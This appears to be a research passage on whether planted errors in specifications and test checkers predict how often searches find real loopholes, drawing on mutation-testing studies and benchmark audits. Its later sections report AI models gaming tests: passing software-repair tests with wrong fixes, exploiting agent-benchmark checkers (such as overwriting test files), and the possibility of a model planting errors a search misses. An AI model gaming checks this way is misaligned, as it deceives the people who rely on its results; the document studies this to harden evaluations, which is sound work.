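Ojdanic and colleagues also compared four tools for planting faults. IBIR, which reverses common patterns of real repairs, produced an exact behavioural match for 76% of the real faults. PiTest, which applies simple rules, matched 65%, and a tool that uses a small language model to replace parts of the code matched 61%. A tool that learned from past bug fixes matched only 10%, partly because it produced far fewer mutants. IBIR still did better than the others when the comparison used equal numbers of mutants. Real repairs can therefore be a good source of mutation operators, even though close textual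 similarity does not predict similar behaviour.

Two features of the study may have produced too many matches. If only one test exposes a real fault, any mutant that fails just that test counts as an exact match, even if the two programs behave very differently on other inputs. The tools also planted faults only in parts of the program that the real fix had changed. An experimenter with a new draft doesn't know where its real errors are, although a short formula has few places where they could be.

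### Errors based on misunderstandings

An experimenter can base planted errors on people's misunderstandings instead of on edits to the text. Prasad, Greenman and colleagues (2024) did this for three programming assignments at a US university. Before programming, students could write examples of inputs and expected outputs, which software checked against a correct solution. If an example failed the check, the student might have misunderstood the assignment.

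Prasad and colleagues grouped thousands of rejected examples by the misunderstanding that likely caused them, then wrote faulty solutions, called conceptual mutants, with the same misunderstandings. For example, some students in an assignment on comparing documents treated "A" and "a" as different words, so one mutant did the same. They chose five or six mutants per assignment and tested them on a later group of students. A rejected example counted as explained if it agreed with only one or two of the mutants, since that points to a specific misunderstanding.

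| Assignment | Mutants written by experts, 2021 students | Mutants based on students' mistakes, 2022 students |
|---|---|---|
| Document similarity | 23 of 987 (2.3%) | 141 of 591 (23.9%) |
| Book recommendations | 68 of 1,197 (5.7%) | 49 of 462 (10.6%) |
| File system | 145 of 3,121 (4.6%) | 105 of 895 (11.7%) |

The experts had watched students work on these assignments for several years, but their mutants explained far fewer of the mistakes than the new ones did. About 70% of the rejected examples were typing errors and other mistakes that reveal no misunderstanding, so even a perfect set could have explained only about 30%. The columns cover different groups of students, which may account for part of the difference. The results also show only that the new mutants match mistakes people make, not whether they are as hard for a search to find as real errors.

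To adapt the method to specifications, the experimenter could give several people the requirements in plain language, along with a set of example runs, and ask which runs are acceptable. Suppose several of them accept a run in which a robot stands still just before an alarm and then drives on, but the reference specification rejects it. The experimenter can then plant this error by writing a version of the specification that accepts the run. If a language model will write the specifications, the experimenter can ask the model the same questions.

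Language models can also write the planted errors, but the information they get affects how hard the errors are to find. Kiele (2026), in *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing*, gave a model the existing tests along with the program, which made its mutants better at revealing gaps in the tests. That is useful for improving tests but would distort a detection rate, because a model told which errors a search usually finds could plant the ones the search misses and make the rate too low. An experimenter who wants a representative set of errors should therefore tell the model nothing about the search.

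### Mistakes that small edits miss

Changing one symbol can reproduce a slip, such as the missing "always" that Greenman and colleagues often found, but three other kinds of mistake are harder to plant.

Deleting G ¬h, the requirement that the robot never enter the hazard zone, has the same effect on the specification as forgetting to write it. But an experimenter can delete only requirements that somebody wrote down, and those are probably the more obvious ones. A language model may guess that a hazard zone is off limits even if the specification doesn't include that rule. It is less likely to guess that the robot must not park in a fire doorway, especially if several human reviewers didn't think of that either. Tests that use deleted clauses may therefore overestimate how well the search finds requirements that nobody thought of.

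Experimenters can reduce this problem by deleting requirements that the specification's author added only after an incident or an audit, because somebody had already forgotten those. A good candidate for deletion would be a rule against unrequested changes, like the ones missing from the AppWorld and WorkArena checkers.

A specification can have a correct formula but a misleading proposition. Suppose the software treats d, "the robot delivers its parcel", as true when the parcel leaves the robot's tray. The robot can then satisfy F d ("eventually d") by dropping the parcel on the stairs. Editing the formula can't reproduce this mistake, so the experimenter has to change the program that computes d for the changed specification and leave the reference specification's version intact.

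Some specification errors come from wrong assumptions about the environment. For example, an owner who believes that alarms sound only when the robot starts work may write a → F s, which opens a loophole if alarms can sound later. An experimenter can plant such mistakes by taking changes that screening discarded as harmless in a narrow environment and running the search in a wider one where they open loopholes.

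The last two methods work because the experimenter knows the right definition or environment. No method can plant the omission of a requirement that everyone has forgotten, because the reference omits it too. The detection rate for such errors has to be measured on real cases that people discovered later.

### Coupling without similar text

Ojdanic and colleagues' results suggest that a planted error can be coupled to a real one without resembling it. For some specifications, we can prove that a witness for the planted error is also a witness for the real one. Let φ be the reference, μ a version with a planted error and ν a version with a real one. Suppose every feasible run that satisfies μ also satisfies ν. A witness for μ satisfies μ and violates φ, so it also satisfies ν and is therefore a witness for the real error.

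Suppose an author forgets both the hazard clause and the alarm clause, leaving only F d, while the experimenter plants a smaller error by deleting just the hazard clause. The short cut through the hazard zone is a loophole in both versions. A large omission opens every loophole that a smaller omission within it would open, so random sampling that ignores the text of the specification will find the large omission at least as often as the small one.

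This argument doesn't necessarily extend to other searches. A search that reads or runs the faulty specification receives ν and may behave differently than it would with μ. The condition also fails if the real error tightens part of the specification, because ν may then reject the witness. And the argument doesn't cover requirements missing from φ.

Gopinath and colleagues describe another way coupling could fail. Earlier support for coupling came from large sets of artificial faults made by combining simple ones. Tests that kill the simple mutants might catch 90% or more of these combinations, but real faults might be concentrated in the rest, because people don't make mistakes at random.

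Two findings would count strongly against using planted errors:

- **Different detection rates.** If a search found 90% of planted omissions but only 40% of real ones in the same specifications, the estimate of missed loopholes would be far too low.
- **A different ranking of searches.** If one search found more planted errors than another but fewer real ones, the measurement would lead developers to choose the wrong search.

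### A validation study

The literature seems to contain no study that ran the same search on planted and real errors in formal specifications and compared the results. Such a study could work as follows:

1. The experimenter collects specifications that somebody has corrected, along with the earlier faulty versions. The corrected version serves as the reference.
2. The experimenter checks that each pair is genuine and differs only in the correction.
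3. The screening removes faulty versions that open no loophole.
4. Someone who hasn't seen the real errors plants others in the corrected specifications.
5. The search runs on all the faulty versions in random order, with the same information and budget, and nothing indicates which errors are real.
6. The experimenter compares detection rates for each class of error.

The first two steps may take the most work. Just and colleagues began with 1,179 candidate fixes and kept 357, after removing those they couldn't compile, reproduce or separate from other changes. Collections prepared by others also need checking. Jahangirova and colleagues checked whether the faulty code, the fix and the training data matched the original report, and whether the data was realistic. Only 47 of the 305 faults (15.4%) met all four conditions. In some cases the people who built the collection had invented the fix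 or shortened the training, and shortened training could itself cause poor performance.

Planted and real errors should be compared class by class, because the classes may occur in different proportions in each group. Weighting by class can correct the total for this difference, but only if the search finds planted and real errors equally often within each class.

The number of real errors will usually limit how precisely a study can compare detection rates for planted and real errors. With 30 real and 300 planted errors in a class, and a detection rate of 70% for both, the 95% interval for the difference is about plus or minus 17 percentage points. Planting 3,000 errors would barely narrow it. With 200 errors of each kind, the interval would be about plus or minus 9 points. A small study that finds no significant difference therefore doesn't show that planted and real errors are equally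 hard to find.

If the search found real errors less often than planted ones, multiplying future detection rates by a correction factor would be risky unless the ratio between the two rates stayed stable across many specifications. Briand and colleagues tried to scale up their defect estimates, and the attempt failed.

#### Which real errors get into the collection

Someone has to notice an error before it can be corrected, so collections of corrected errors are likely to overrepresent those that are easy to find. This bias is worst if the collection comes from the same kind of search that the study tests. If an AI agent found all the errors in a collection, a similar agent will probably find most of them again.

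*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) shows how much a collection of errors can depend on who looked for them. Rajan had AI models attack the tests of 49 software-repair tasks. An attack succeeded if its code passed the tests but behaved differently from a known correct fix. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 22.4% of the tasks, and the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 on an average of 57.8%. Some of these differences in behavior may be harmless. When Rajan counted only those on inputs the task description mentions, the figures were 8.2% and 21.8%. By either count, a collection based on the older model's attacks would leave out many flaws that the newer one can exploit.

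Translation exercises reveal some errors that no search would find. Students or language models translate requirements into temporal logic, and a computer can compare every answer with a reference. However, the formulas are usually short.

A language model may also have memorised a published correction. When Rajan withheld the correct fix from Claude Sonnet 5.5 and asked for a wrong one that would pass the tests, 28 of the model's 91 passing answers matched the correct fix. Rajan notes that the model may have memorised the fixes, or that the correct fix may be the shortest code that passes. A model that has memorised a correction can use it to identify the missing requirement, so the validation study should use real errors that were corrected after the model's training.

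### Loopholes in agent benchmarks

Real errors could be taken from the checking programs of AI benchmarks. The largest collection comes from an audit of 1,968 command-line tasks. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* reports 3,632 exploits in 323 of them, or about 11 per affected task. Many of these exploits probably rely on the same flaw, so the experimenter would first have to group them, for instance by whether one repair stops them all.

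The number of exploitable tasks is uncertain. *Terminal Wrench* reports the same number of exploits but 331 tasks, and *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening* reports 409. All these audits used a language model, with some human checks, to judge what counted as an exploit. An experimenter should therefore rerun the exploits and confirm that each one passes the checker without completing the task.

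These are also flaws in checking programs, and many of them, such as letting an agent overwrite a test file, have no counterpart in temporal logic. Results for such flaws therefore apply more to other checking programs than to formulas. Even for checking programs, the experimenter should separate attacks on the grading machinery from gaps in what the checker requires, because deleting a rejection statement imitates only the gaps.

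The validation study also needs corrected versions. Automated repair has produced many, but some still contain loopholes. After the repairs in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening*, Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 63% of its attacks on Terminal Bench when it could read the checker's code. A repaired checker can be used to show that one particular loophole is closed, but it can't yet be trusted as a reference.

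*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* uses tasks from the same benchmark but leaves the checkers unchanged, so it can't supply the planted errors for such a comparison.

Rajan's study includes a collection of test gaps found without deliberate attacks. It draws on 5,016 runs that developers had used to train a coding agent, all of which had passed their tests. Rajan identified 324 wrong fixes among them and, for 290 of these, wrote an extra test that the correct fix passes and the wrong one fails. Each of the 290 cases supplies a faulty checker (the original tests) and a version with one gap closed. The collection includes only gaps that the agent's work revealed, and language models alone judged which fixes were wrong.

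Rajan also found flaws in the graders of scientific tasks by altering correct results, for example by adding noise, rescaling values or replacing them with "not a number". Of 40 graders tested with 780 altered outputs, 5 accepted clearly wrong results. One checked only the number of rows and the smallest value in each table, so it gave full marks even when the locations the task asked for were missing.

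AI attackers exploited none of these five flaws. Claude Sonnet 5.5 made separate attempts with and without access to the tests, and an agent with up to an hour per task also failed on the four tasks it finished. This is close to the real-error half of the validation study, because Rajan found the flaws by a method that didn't depend on the attackers. But zero out of five is compatible with a detection rate of up to about 43%. The attackers were also looking for ways to avoid the work, and some of these flaws save little work. One grader accepted a map whose values were all 34% too high, but an agent would still have to produce an otherwise correct map to exploit this.
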